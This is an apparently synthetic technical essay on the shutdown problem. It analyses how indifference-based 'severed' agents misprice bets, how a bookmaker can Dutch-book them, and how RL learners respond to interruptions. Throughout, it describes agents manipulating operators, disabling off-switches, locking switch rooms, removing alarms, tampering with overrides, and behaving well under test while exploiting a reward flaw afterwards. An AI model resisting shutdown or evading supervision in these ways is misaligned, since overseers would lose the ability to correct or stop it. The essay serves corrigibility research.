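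A press is useful because of the information that severing throws away. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that people who intervene give an agent a credible signal that carrying on could end very badly, especially if they can also express how worried they are. An agent that takes the signal into account should raise its probability of a rare catastrophe, and may then prefer to shut down. In the formula, a credible signal makes the bracket large, but the severed agent sees the signal and still bets as if the bracket were zero.

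Thorstad illustrates a related kind of neglect with a bad argument against paying taxes. Either you will go to jail for not paying or you won't, and in both cases you will wish you had kept the money. The argument fails because people who pay are less likely to go to jail. Thorstad is criticizing a different design, which trains agents to have no preference about how long they run. A taxpayer who accepts this argument overlooks an effect of their own choice, whereas the agent at the plant overlooks the reason for someone else's choice.

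When hazards are rarer, the agent loses less per ticket, but its error is larger in proportion to the price. Dividing the fair price by the agent's price gives P(B | H)/P(B), which is about 8 in the example. If hazards occurred on one day in a thousand and the operator were just as attentive, the ratio would be about 43. A neighbour who spent £1 on tickets could then expect to get back £43, and could buy more tickets to make up for the low price of each. For the rarest hazards, the agent's losses are probably limited by how much it can pay.

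### When only normal utility values money

U_S may reward a safe shutdown regardless of how much money is left. The severed agent then ignores payments after a press and values a bet at (1 − w) times the money it expects under do(no B).

This makes the agent much easier to exploit. If it sells a ticket on hazard and press, the price it receives counts whenever there is no press, but it owes the payout only when there is one. It will sell for any positive price, so its average loss rises from 0.0792 to almost the full 0.09. It will also sell a ticket on the press alone for a penny, even if the ticket pays £1 million. The correct weight gave the right price for this bet when both functions valued money, but it no longer protects the agent.

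The agent will now pay up to 10 pence, instead of 8.9, for a ticket on a hazard without a press, because it also disregards the price on days with a press. The fair price is still one penny. If the neighbour offers a bet on a hazard with a refund when there is no press, the agent doesn't care what the price is, because all the gains and losses fall on days when it places no value on money.

Severing doesn't cause all of this. An agent with accurate beliefs and the same two utility functions would also sell, for next to nothing, promises to pay after a press, much as someone with no heirs might happily take on debts that fall due after their death. The bet on a hazard with a refund if there *is* a press isolates the error in belief, because its gains and losses all fall on days when U_N applies. The accurate agent will pay 1.1 pence for it, and the severed agent will pay 10.

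U_S might also value money more than U_N does. Suppose it values a pound k times as much. The price the agent puts on a press is then

wk / (1 − w + wk)

With the correct weight and k = 10, this comes to about 0.55, so the agent would pay 55 pence for the ticket worth 10.8 pence. In bets on a press, the scale of the shutdown utility affects the price in the same way as the weight. Designers who set that scale for another reason, such as making the agent take shutdown seriously, would unintentionally change these bets. For the bet on a hazard with a refund if there is no press, the agent's price stays at the wrong value of 0.10 for any k above zero.

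Including the money in U_S wouldn't help an agent that uses the compensation formula. As with the stopping routine on the building site, the agent's compensation would grow to cover the loss, so it would still make the £1 million promise for a penny. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* formalizes the requirement that an agent bet sanely and proves that it conflicts with a weak form of indifference.

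### Contracts with the same form

An agent that runs a plant has to buy things, and the value of many ordinary contracts depends on whether the plant is running and why it stopped. The agent can therefore end up betting on its own off-switch even if nobody offers it an explicit wager or its owners forbid it to accept one.

Suppose each leak causes £10,000 of damage, and an insurer sells separate policies for leaks that lead to a shutdown and leaks that don't. The expected claims are £900 a day on the first policy and £100 a day on the second, but the severed agent estimates them at £108 and £892. If the insurer charges £1,000 a day for the first policy, a cautious owner might gladly pay it, but the agent would consider the price about nine times too high. If the insurer charges £300 a day for the second, the agent would buy it as a bargain and lose £200 a day on average.

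A service contract can work like a called-off bet. An emergency crew comes out whenever the operator presses the button, and offers two tariffs. One is a flat £3,000 per shutdown. The other is £10,000 if the crew finds a leak and nothing if it was a false alarm. On days without a press, the owner pays nothing under either tariff. The severed agent expects the second tariff to cost £1,000 per shutdown, so it chooses it. The true average is £8,333. Over a thousand days, the owner pays £900,000 instead of £324,000.

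Forward purchases, in which a buyer fixes the price of a later delivery, raise the same problem. Suppose the plant has promised goods to a customer and must buy replacements if it shuts down. Replacements cost £50 after a false alarm, when the plant restarts within the hour, and £500 after a leak, when it stays closed for a week. A supplier offers a fixed price of £200 for whatever replacements the plant needs after a shutdown. The agent declines because it estimates that replacements would cost an average of £95 per shutdown without this agreement, when the actual average is £425.

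The suppliers don't need to know how the agent works or intend to harm it. Each publishes its prices, and the agent picks the contracts that are worst for its owner. A rule against gambling on the button wouldn't cover these contracts, and a rule against every contract whose value depends on a shutdown would leave the plant without insurance or repairs. The owner could have a person approve each contract, but that person would need to compare the shutdown records with the leak records.

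## Mistaken, incoherent, or concerned with other worlds

The agent at the plant loses an average of £79.20 over a thousand daily tickets, but a bookmaker would rather have bets that make money whatever happens. Whether he can find them depends on the severed model's role in the agent. The agent may believe the model, use it only for planning, or have accurate beliefs and a utility function that ignores most days. All three kinds of agent can quote the same prices before a press.

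### Prices that fit together

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose money in every possible case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a supplement to its article on Bayesian epistemology, gives an example. Someone is 51% confident that a statement is true and also 51% confident that it is false. He will pay 51 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true, and another 51 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it is false. The two tickets cost him $1.02 and always pay $1 in total.

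The Dutch book theorem extends this to anyone whose prices break the rules of probability. Under those rules, no ticket has a negative price, a ticket on a certainty costs as much as it pays, and a ticket that pays if either of two incompatible events happens costs the same as separate tickets on each. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti both argued that a person's degrees of belief should obey the rules because breaking them exposes the person to such losses. According to the encyclopedia's full entry, *Dutch Book Arguments*, Ramsey mentioned the idea only in passing, while de Finetti introduced the word "incoherent" for degrees of belief that allow a Dutch book.

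Suppose the agent at the plant charged 1.08 pence for a ticket that pays £1 on a hazard with a press and 8.92 pence for one on a hazard without a press, but would pay 12 pence for one on a hazard of either kind. A bookmaker could buy the first two for 10 pence, sell the agent the third and keep 2 pence every day. In the severed model the third ticket's price is 10 pence, so the bookmaker can't make this profit.

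In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse theorem, that if an agent's prices obey the rules of probability, no finite set of bets at those prices can guarantee it a loss. By its own probabilities, the agent expects to break even on each bet, and therefore on the whole set. A set that lost in every case would instead have a negative expected value under any probabilities.

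The severed model's four probabilities are all positive and add up to 1, so by the converse theorem, no set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to an agent that believes the model. Suppose the neighbour combines two of his best bets. He buys a ticket on hazard and press from the agent for 1.08 pence and sells the agent a ticket on a hazard without a press for 8.92 pence. The agent loses almost 16 pence a day on average, but it gains 92 pence on the one day in a hundred when a hazard occurs and nobody presses. If the neighbour covers his loss in that case with further bets at the agent's prices, the agent gains in some other case.

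Called-off bets don't avoid this problem. A ticket that pays £1 on a hazard, with its 10 pence price refunded if there is no press, is equivalent to two ordinary tickets, one paying £1 if there is a hazard and a press, and the other paying 10 pence if there is no press. The severed agent prices these at 1.08 and 8.92 pence, which again add up to 10 pence. A wrong probability for the press also passes the test, since replacing 0.108 with 0.25 gives another consistent set of probabilities.

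Coherence requires only that an agent's prices be consistent with one another. Matching them to the world takes a separate rule, such as the philosopher David Lewis's Principal Principle, under which someone who supposes that the chance of an event is r must believe in the event to degree r. An agent that accepted the plant's figures and still gave a leak a probability of 10% after a press would break this rule. Richard Pettigrew gave a Dutch book argument for the principle, but *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that its bets guarantee only an expected loss, which is weaker evidence of irrationality than a sure one. The severed agent's losses so far are also only expected losses, and the agent is like a weather forecaster whose forecasts are consistent with one another but often wrong.

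### A guaranteed loss

The protection disappears if the agent plans with the severed model but learns in the ordinary way from what it sees. Before the button's state is settled, such an agent sells the called-off ticket on a leak for 10 pence. Once it sees a press, it puts the chance of a leak at 83.3% and will pay 83.3 pence for a £1 ticket on one. A bookmaker can therefore buy the ticket from the agent for 10 pence and sell it back for 83.3 pence.

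Lewis proved that this kind of gap always allows a sure loss in a handout for a Princeton seminar in 1972, and Paul Teller published the proof the following year, as *Dutch Strategy Theorems for Conditionalization and Superconditionalization* (2018) recounts. Lewis was interested in people who plan to revise their beliefs by some rule other than conditioning. In the "natural learning scenarios" that *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) describes, all such people are exploitable. A simplified version in *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* uses a called-off bet, and it carries over to the plant with the directions of the bets reversed. The bookmaker makes up to three trades:

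1. Before the button settles, he buys a £1 ticket on a hazard from the agent for 10 pence, with a refund if there is no press.
2. At the same time, he sells the agent a ticket that pays 73.3 pence if there is a press. The agent gives a press a probability of 0.108, so it considers 7.92 pence a fair price.
3. If the button goes down, he sells the agent an ordinary £1 ticket on a hazard for 83.3 pence.

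After a press, the agent holds one ticket on a hazard and owes the payout on another, so a leak makes no difference to its finances. It has received 10 pence for one ticket and paid 83.3 for the other, so it is 73.3 pence short. The ticket on the press covers this shortfall exactly, so the agent's net loss is the 7.92 pence it paid for that ticket. It also pays this amount on days without a press.

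| What happens | Called-off ticket (pence) | Ticket on a press (pence) | Later hazard ticket (pence) | Agent's total (pence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press and hazard | −90.00 | +65.41 | +16.67 | −7.92 |
| Press, no hazard | +10.00 | +65.41 | −83.33 | −7.92 |
| No press | 0 | −7.92 | 0 | −7.92 |

In general, the agent loses

P(B) × [P(H | B) − P(H)]

for each £1 of stake. This is the covariance of hazard and press once more, and so the same amount that the severed agent lost on average. The difference is that the bookmaker now collects it every day and can raise the stakes without taking any risk.

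The bookmaker doesn't need to know anything about gas leaks either. He needs only the agent's own prices, and he would make the same profit if 10% were the accurate figure after a press and 83.3% the mistaken one. The neighbour in the earlier examples, by contrast, made money because he knew how often leaks and presses went together.

The agent considers each trade exactly fair when it is offered, so it might decline them all. The proof in *Dutch Strategy Theorems for Conditionalization and Superconditionalization* avoids this problem by making every trade slightly attractive to the agent. At the plant, the bookmaker could improve each of his three prices by a penny. The agent would then expect to gain from every trade, and the bookmaker would still make at least 4.9 pence a day.

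Foresight doesn't prevent the agent's loss unless the bookmaker makes the third trade conditional on the first two. The agent can predict that after a press it will pay 83.3 pence for a ticket worth 10 by its planning model. But by that model the first two trades are fair and only the third loses money, so refusing the first two gains it nothing. It would pay up to 7.92 pence a day for a lock that stopped it from buying hazard tickets after a press. With the lock, it would still lose 7.92 pence on average, though no longer for certain, plus the price of the lock.

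The agent's distrust of its own later judgement breaks a rule that philosophers call Reflection. If you suppose that you will later give an event a probability of r, the rule requires you to give it r now on that supposition. Most philosophers accept exceptions. In David Christensen's example, a man has just taken a drug that will make him believe within the hour that he can fly, and he would be foolish to defer to that belief now. The severed planner treats its own inference from a press as if such a drug had caused it, even though its later belief is the accurate one.

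Philosophers dispute how much a loss of this kind proves about a person. *Dutch Book Arguments* explains, following Bas van Fraassen, that the bookmaker is certain to profit only if the person is committed in advance to a particular way of departing from conditioning. He can't exploit someone who has made no plan for revising a belief. A computer program is more vulnerable, because its rule for revising beliefs may be fixed in its code. A certain profit also requires the agent to find out every day whether there was a press. If the signal sometimes failed to reach the agent, the third trade would sometimes not take place, and the bookmaker could lose on his called-off ticket.

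Brian Skyrms proved a converse here too: an agent that always updates by conditioning is safe from these strategies. The agent at the plant could meet that standard by planning with the true distribution or by conditioning the severed model itself. The second option would make it coherent, but it would learn nothing from the operator. A press would leave its price for a hazard ticket at 10 pence, so it would never offer the bookmaker a second price. The neighbour would still collect his average of 7.92 pence.

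### Accurate beliefs and unusual concerns

The agent with Taylor's die can lose the same money without holding a false belief or changing its mind. It can know exactly how often presses come with leaks and how much its cheap tickets will cost its owners. But almost all of those losses happen on days when the button works normally, and those days have no value under its utility function. On the rare days when the mechanism forces the button down, leaks are no more common than usual, so 10 pence is a fair price and the agent loses nothing by its own utility function.

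Armstrong and O'Rourke's coin example already showed that an agent can be certain of tails, or simply have nothing at stake on heads, and bet in the same way. The point holds for belief and value in general. Let p(s) be the probability that an agent gives to a state s, and v(s) the value to it of an extra pound in that state. If it pays for its ticket in every state, the most that it will pay for a £1 ticket on s is

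p(s) × v(s) / (the sum of p × v over all states)

The price depends only on the product of belief and value, so a low price may mean that the agent thinks the state is unlikely or that it has little use for money in that state.

The severed model's prices can therefore come from an agent whose beliefs match the true distribution exactly, provided that it values money as follows.

| State | True probability | Value of an extra pound | Product |
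|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard and press | 0.090 | 0.12 | 0.0108 |
| Hazard, no press | 0.010 | 8.92 | 0.0892 |
| Press, no hazard | 0.018 | 5.40 | 0.0972 |
| Neither | 0.882 | 0.91 | 0.8028 |

The last column is the severed model. An agent with these beliefs and values will accept and refuse the same small bets on hazards and presses as an agent that believes the severed model and values every pound equally. No record of such bets, however long, could distinguish the two agents.

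Statisticians and economists call a utility function state-dependent if the value of a prize depends on the state in which it arrives. A spare generator, for example, is worth more during a power cut. *State-Dependent Utilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1990) examines how this affects the standard methods of deriving a person's probabilities from their preferences. Those methods give a unique set of probabilities only after the investigator has decided which prizes are worth the same in every state, and a different decision can give a different set.

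Their example uses two currencies whose exchange rate depends on the state, and a similar case can be built at the plant. Suppose the agent can redeem a voucher for £8.33 on a day with a hazard and a press, £0.11 on a day with a hazard and no press, £0.19 on a day with a false alarm, and £1.10 on a quiet day. An investigator who trades in pounds, and assumes that a pound is always worth the same to the agent, will conclude that the agent believes the severed model. A colleague who trades in vouchers with the same agent, and assumes that a voucher is always worth the same to it, will conclude from the same preferences that it believes the true distribution.

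Schervish and his colleagues also described choices that would separate belief from value. An auxiliary experiment would determine both the prize and the state, so the agent's own estimate of the state would no longer matter. But nobody can run a lottery whose prizes include a gas leak or its absence, so these choices have to remain hypothetical. The builders of an artificial agent may have better evidence of its beliefs and values than its bets, since they can read the utility function they wrote. They can also read the agent's forecasts if it keeps them separate from its plans.

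The problem is worse when the agent gives some states no value. A bet that pays only on ordinary days is worth nothing to the die agent at any odds, so an investigator can't use it to learn what the agent believes about those days. The agent will also bet badly on the die itself. It would pay up to £1 for a ticket that returns £1 if the die overrode the button, because it gets its money back in the only case it counts. If the chance of each override is one in a million, the ticket is worth two ten-thousandths of a penny. At a price of £1, the agent can never gain and almost always loses. This isn't strictly a Dutch book, because the agent breaks even on an override day.

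This agent differs from a believer in the severed model in a way unrelated to betting. If the die agent discovered that the button was working normally, every course of action, including shutting down, would be worth zero to it, so the design depends on hiding the die's result. A believer in the severed model, which merely has false beliefs about hazards and presses, would still have a reason to obey.

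### What the owners are dealing with

Most of the designs so far, like the die example, change what the agent values and leave its beliefs alone. These include Armstrong's original compensation, Taylor's device, and the causal counterfactual of Armstrong and O'Rourke. A design would make the agent literally mistaken only if it built the independence of hazard and press into the world model the agent uses for everything.

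Olah and Taylor's rule is harder to classify, because the severed formula covers only the agent's action before the button's state is settled. If the agent then treats a press as ordinary evidence, as the agents in the three-step model of Soares and colleagues do, the bookmaker is guaranteed a profit. If it keeps do(B) in force after the press, it loses only on average. The agent built from two parts does the latter, since each part keeps its intervention as it takes in new observations. Causal decision theorists also plan with do(), but they apply it to the agent's own choice, whereas these designs apply it to somebody else's.

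For the owners, the distinction matters most when they want to correct the agent or use what it knows. If the agent learns, it would keep meeting evidence against a false belief, which would gradually weaken the belief unless the agent's builders shielded it. The false belief could also distort the agent's other beliefs. An agent convinced that presses had nothing to do with leaks would need another explanation for why operators smell gas and run to the button, and might decide that their gas detectors were unreliable. But it would have no reason to refuse a free look at the plant's records, since it would believe that more information could only help.

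If an agent has accurate beliefs but unusual concerns, owners who can read its forecasts can obtain the figure of 83.3% and set prices themselves. More data won't change how it bets, because its beliefs are already accurate. The owners would have to change its utility function, and the agent has a reason to oppose that. It cares only about the override days, and on those days paying 83.3 pence for a hazard ticket after a press would be a bad bargain.

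The lock illustrates a further worry about an agent that switches models after a press. Before the press, the agent would pay to stop its later self from acting on the accurate estimate. Owners who wanted the benefit of that estimate would have to prevent the agent from restricting its later self in this way.

None of this changes how much the owners lose. They live through the ordinary days, and the money the agent loses on those days is theirs whether or not its utility function counts it. They can even suffer a guaranteed loss through a coherent agent. Suppose the plant also has a human manager who knows the true figures, and both the manager and the agent trade from the company's account. On the same morning, a dealer buys the called-off hazard ticket from the agent for 10 pence and sells an identical one to the manager for 83.3 pence. If there is no press, both trades are refunded. If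 there is one, the company loses 73.3 pence, whether or not there is a leak.

The dealer can then charge the company 7.92 pence for a ticket that pays 73.3 pence on a press, a price that the manager and the agent both consider fair. He now makes 7.92 pence every day, as the bookmaker did. He doesn't have to wait for anyone to change their mind, because the company holds both opinions at once.

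## Wrong actions where nobody offers a bet

An agent can make the same mistake without trading with anyone. It spends money, time and equipment on precautions that help only in some circumstances, so each precaution is in effect a bet on how often those circumstances arise.

Any plan at the plant has some benefit in each of four cases. Call the benefit x1 if there is a hazard with a press, x2 if there is a hazard without one, x3 if there is a false alarm and x4 if there is neither. The severed model gets each of the four probabilities wrong by 0.0792, so the plan's true average benefit minus the agent's estimate is

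0.0792 × (x1 − x2 − x3 + x4)

Replacing old pipes helps equally in every leak, whether or not anyone presses the button, so the bracket is zero and the agent values the new pipes correctly. It misvalues plans that work better for some combinations of hazard and button press than for others.

### Three decisions at the plant

Suppose that a leak does 100 units of damage if the plant keeps running and 50 if the plant stops, and that both utility functions count the damage.

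The first decision is whether to install equipment to contain leaks while the machinery runs. The equipment costs 5 units a day and is useless once the plant stops. Under the severed model, a leak without a press has probability 0.0892, so the agent expects to save 8.92 units a day and buys the equipment. The true probability is 0.010, which makes the expected saving 1 unit a day, so the purchase wastes 4 units a day.

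The second is whether to install vents that make a shutdown safe during a leak. They cost 3 units a day and prevent the 50 units of damage. The agent gives a leak with a press a probability of 0.0108, so it expects the vents to save 0.54 units a day and declines. The true probability is 0.09, so the vents would save an average of 4.5 units a day, and the owners lose 1.5 units a day without them.

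Both errors come from what the agent believes about the operator. It expects the operator to miss almost nine leaks in ten, but the operator presses the button in nine out of ten. The agent spends heavily on the leaks the operator misses and nothing on the ones the operator catches.

The third decision comes after a press, when the agent can't see directly whether there is a leak. It can stop immediately, or it can finish the current batch and stop in an orderly way. Compared with an immediate stop, an orderly one gains 2 units if all is calm and loses 10 in a leak. The two models value it as follows:

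- severed model: 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = +0.8
- true distribution: 0.167 × 2 − 0.833 × 10 = −8.0

An orderly stop, in which the agent finishes the batch first, is worthwhile only if the chance of a leak is below one in six. The agent puts that chance at one in ten, so it obeys all 108 presses in a thousand days with an orderly stop. That response suits a false alarm, but there is gas in the building for 90 of the presses.

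Only agents that keep do(B) in force after the press, such as the one with Taylor's die, make this third mistake. If Olah and Taylor's agent goes back to treating the press as ordinary evidence, it will stop immediately. But before the press, it would pay up to 0.108 × 0.8, or 0.086 units a day, to disable the immediate stop, just as it would pay for a lock against buying hazard tickets. Disabling the stop would actually lose it 0.864 units a day.

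Other evidence can still lead the agent to the right action. If a sensor gives a reading that is twice as likely with a leak as without one, the severed estimate rises from 10% to 18%, and the agent stops at once. The mistake causes large losses mainly when the operator's press is the best information available, and the owners may employ an operator for such cases.

A wrong estimate doesn't always lead to a wrong action either. If the containment equipment cost 10 units a day, or half a unit, the agent would choose correctly despite overestimating its value ninefold. The agent chooses wrongly in these examples because each cost lies between the true value and the agent's estimate. The earlier designs do better with the same costs.

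| How the agent plans | Value of containment (cost 5) | Value of vents (cost 3) | Value of an orderly stop | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 1.00 | 4.50 | −8.0 | None |
| Compensation | 1.12 | 0 | −8.0 | Declines the vents |
| Fixed weight of 0.25 on a press | 0.84 | 10.42 | −8.0 | None |
| Severing with the correct weight | 8.92 | 0.54 | +0.8 | All three |

The fixed weights work well here because the agent still conditions on the button being pressed, which also lets it use the button as an outcome pump.

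Severing was meant to make agents prepare for shutdown. *Human Control* proves that, under certain assumptions, a severed agent keeps itself able to stop if some course of action allows this and the penalty for failing to stop is large enough. The corresponding proof for a compensated agent has to assume that the agent will still be able to stop no matter what it does first. But the penalty in these proofs depends only on whether the agent shuts down, so even a very large penalty gives the agent no reason to install vents.

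A shutdown utility that counts damage, like the one at the plant, does better. If the designers multiplied it by thirteen, the agent would buy the vents. No multiplier would change the third decision, because by then only U_S matters and the agent still has the wrong probability of a leak.

### Informing the operator and preventing resistance

Suppose the operator relies on a gas alarm in the control room. With the alarm, the operator presses the button in 90% of leaks, and without it in 50%. Each extra press saves 50 units of damage, so the alarm is worth 0.10 × 0.40 × 50, or 2 units a day. The severed agent values the alarm at zero, because the alarm affects only what the operator does, and under do(B) and do(no B) the operator doesn't determine the button's position. The agent would therefore let the alarm's batteries run down even if replacing them cost only a penny.

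*Human Control* lists this as a general failing of causal indifference, which gives an agent no incentive to inform the human properly. In an example from its appendix, an AI system can manipulate an operator who is equally likely to want it on or off. Left alone, she asks for a shutdown exactly when she wants one, but after manipulation she may fail to ask. Manipulating her brings the agent some extra reward. A compensated agent and a severed one both manipulate her and then obey whatever she says. Her average utility is −1/4, whereas an immediate shutdown would have given her zero.

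In that example the agent manipulates the operator for a reward that has nothing to do with the button. In the second of Taylor's two problems, which she credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the motive comes from the design itself. On some of the days when the die blocks the button, people push it, find that nothing happens and try to stop the agent by other means, such as bombs in Taylor's example. The agent prefers to avoid this, so it looks for ways to keep people from interfering after the button fails, such as psychological manipulation.

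At the plant, the other means might be the main power switch. Suppose the designers left the harm from leaks out of U_N, which is the kind of mistake that the button exists to correct, and that cutting the power costs 50 units of production. The operator pushes the button on 10.8% of days, so with a weight of 0.892 on the blocked case, the agent values preventing power cuts at

0.892 × 0.108 × 50 = 4.8 units a day

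If the mechanism blocks the button one day in a million, the actual loss from power cuts for this reason will average about five millionths of a unit a day. The agent would still give up as much as 4.8 units to put a lock on the switch room.

The gas alarm now looks harmful to the agent. Without the alarm, the operator would push on 6.8% of days instead of 10.8%, so the agent would expect fewer power cuts. It would give up almost 1.8 units a day to remove the alarm, even though the alarm saves 2 units a day.

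Unlike in the bad bets, the agent here is right about what people would do if the button failed, and it can know that the button hardly ever fails. It cares about the failure because it is designed to plan for a world in which someone pushed the button and nothing happened. Plain do(no B) has the same effect, since it holds the button up and leaves the push in place.

The reverse problem arises on days when the mechanism pushes the button down. On most of those days nobody wanted a shutdown, so the staff will find the plant idle for no reason and try to restart it. If U_S rewards staying off, the agent has a motive to prepare against the restart as well.

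Taylor considers telling people not to use other means when the button fails, but dismisses the idea as brittle and unrealistic. This idea also conflicts with current advice on AI agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends override mechanisms that operate outside the agent's own reasoning and that the agent cannot tamper with. The steps escalate from slowing the agent down, to isolating it, to terminating it. An agent that plans for a failed button has a reason to tamper with every step after the first.

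### Learners that leave overrides out

The designs so far plan with a model of the world and remove the press from it. Many systems instead use reinforcement learning, in which they try actions, receive rewards and gradually estimate how good each action is in each situation. Such a system can learn about its supervisors from experience, including things its designers would prefer it not to learn.

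*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time. When the robot is out in the rain, a person switches it off and carries it indoors, and it gets no reward. The designers want the robot to fetch boxes, but it learns from the interruptions to stay inside.

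Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. During the interruption, the agent follows an imposed policy, such as stepping back from a cliff. They call an agent safely interruptible if its learning still tends towards the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

Whether an agent learns to avoid situations that lead to interruption can depend on one term in its learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa both estimate the value of an action as the immediate reward plus a discounted value for what comes next. Q-learning bases that second value on the best action available in the new situation, while Sarsa bases it on the action the agent actually takes there. If an interruption forces a poor action, Sarsa lowers its estimate of the situations that led to it, and so learns to avoid them.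 Q-learning doesn't lower its estimate in this way, because it calculates the value as if the agent will be free to take the best action.

A small example in their proof shows how this can lower an agent's reward. In one state, the agent can earn 0.9 at every step. It can also move to a second state and earn 1 at every step, but there an interruption may force it to earn nothing and return to the first state. Each step of delay halves the value of a reward. Staying is worth 1.8, while moving is worth 2 if nobody interrupts and less than 1.75 if interruptions happen at least half the time. In that case, an agent that took account of interruptions would stay, but a Q-learner moves and earns less.

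Orseau and Armstrong also repair Sarsa. Their version, Safe Sarsa, takes the next value from an action that the agent's own policy would have chosen, even if the interruption imposed a different one. They prove a similar result for an idealised agent that learns in any deterministic computable environment.

These learners resemble a severed agent that gives a press a weight of zero. In the plant, if the agent's observations include everything relevant, a Q-learner plans for leaks at their true rate and expects nobody to help, so it would buy the containment equipment and decline the vents. Orseau and Armstrong recognise the second fault. They write that an agent scheduled to be shut down at 2 a.m. every night should arrange its work so that stopping does little harm, and that this may need a completely different solution.

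*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the theory to any situation where the executed action can differ from the one the agent chose. The paper distinguishes two ways an agent might resist such changes. The agent can steer towards situations where changes are less likely, for instance by disabling an off-switch, or it can adjust its policy to avoid triggering them.

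In the main experiment, the agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality. One time in ten, it gets the option it didn't choose. Doing the task properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before letting the agent act in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor forces the real agent to abort, and it loses 3.

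Langlois and Everitt trained four algorithms a hundred times each, and all hundred runs of any given algorithm reached the same policy. "Virtual Sarsa", like Safe Sarsa, uses the action the agent's own policy would choose next, while "empirical Sarsa" uses the action actually executed. Evolution strategies search for the policy with the highest total reward. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the experiment.

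| Learner | Where it chooses to act | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but has to abort | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but has to abort | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Behaves properly | Exploits | 2.7 |
| What the supervisor wants | Reality | Behaves properly | Behaves properly | 1.8 |

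Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa began training with the behaviour the supervisor wanted, because of how the program broke ties. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa then switched to a policy that the supervisor blocked almost every time, and they kept to it however often they were blocked. Evolution strategies took far longer to train, but learned to behave well under test and cheat afterwards.

Langlois and Everitt say the lowest-scoring learners are arguably the most desirable, because their attempts to cheat are obvious to the supervisor. This argument depends on having a supervisor who catches them. If the checks stopped, the learner would exploit the flaw freely.

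Two further experiments, adapted from earlier work by Leike and colleagues, show that this blindness is indiscriminate. In one, an agent crossing a grid has a 50% chance of being permanently interrupted at a certain square unless it first disables its off-switch. In the other, it can get a small reward by drinking whisky, after which a random action replaces its chosen one 90% of the time. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off-switch alone and drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. Virtual Sarsa was less consistent than the others in the off-switch experiment, with single runs wavering between disabling the switch and leaving it alone, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to unstable training.

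No learner got both right, because each either took account of all changes to its actions or ignored them all. A designer can get both right with one algorithm by deciding in advance which changes belong to the world and which are overrides. For the whisky, the designer records the action the agent chose, not the random one that replaced it. This method works only if the change depends solely on the agent's choice in its current situation, so it doesn't work for the supervisor who runs the agent's policy in simulation.

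Another test measured how badly a blind learner can do. Three levers give rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and a mechanism favours whichever levers the agent's policy makes least likely. Q-learning settled on the first lever and received an average reward of −0.46, worse than choosing at random. Evolution strategies put most of their probability on the worst lever and received 0.55.

Arbital doubts that results of this kind carry over to more capable systems. Q-learning leaves the button alone because it cannot represent an interruption, and an agent that understood that it would achieve less if switched off would probably not share that limitation. The article adds that the press reported Orseau and Armstrong's paper as a general solution to the off-switch problem, though as far as the article's writers know, neither Orseau nor Armstrong had claimed this.

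### Overrides that cluster in danger

The guarantees also depend on how much experience the agent gets of dangerous situations. Operators interrupt when the agent is close to danger rather than at random, so it has the least experience of its own actions in the situations where they matter most.

Orseau and Armstrong's proof for Q-learning requires the agent to try every action in every state over and over, and to be able to reach any state from any other. A supervisor who always pulls the robot back breaks the first condition, and a fatal fall breaks the second. They therefore let some interruptions fail at random, and make failures rarer over time. In one schedule, an interruption at step t succeeds with probability 1 − c/log t, where c is a constant of at most 1. If c is 1 and the logarithm is natural, one interruption in fourteen would still fail after a million steps. A smaller c leads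 to fewer accidents, but the agent also learns less about cliffs.

If the supervisor sees something the agent can't, the proof doesn't apply, because it assumes that the agent's current state contains everything relevant. Suppose a Q-learner runs the plant but can't observe the gas, and updates its estimates from whatever action was actually carried out. After 1,000 days, it has experienced 892 days of running without protection, with 10 leaks, and 108 days of stopping, with 90 leaks.

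From the first record, the agent learns that running unprotected leads to an average of 100 × 10/892, or about 1.1, units of leak damage a day. This estimate is accurate only while the operator is there. If the owners end training and send the operator home, the damage rises to 10 units a day, but the agent still won't pay 5 for protection. Langlois and Everitt warn about a similar case, in which a supervisor keeps a self-driving car on the road during training but not afterwards.

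The second record is more misleading. From it, the agent estimates that each stop loses 50 × 90/108, or about 42 units, when stopping on a day of its own choosing would lose 5 on average. The agent has blamed the shutdowns for the leaks that caused them, much as someone might conclude from a hospital's records that hospitals make people ill. The learner treats its own stop as if an operator had ordered it, which is the reverse of the severed agent's mistake of treating the operator's press as independent of the world. Stops at random times would correct the record, but they would also interrupt much safe work.

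A learner can instead take each override as a sign that it was doing something wrong, and try to avoid the next one. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studies agents that learn from an emergency stop, which a supervisor triggers when something bad happens. The agent doesn't know the true reward. It receives −1 when a stop occurs and 0 otherwise.

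How much such an agent learns depends on when the supervisor steps in. If every departure from the best policy triggers a stop, the agent can avoid stops only by following that policy. If only one bad action in one state triggers a stop, many policies avoid it, and most of them may be useless. In one test, the supervisor stopped a lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground. An agent trained with an existing method only to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground.

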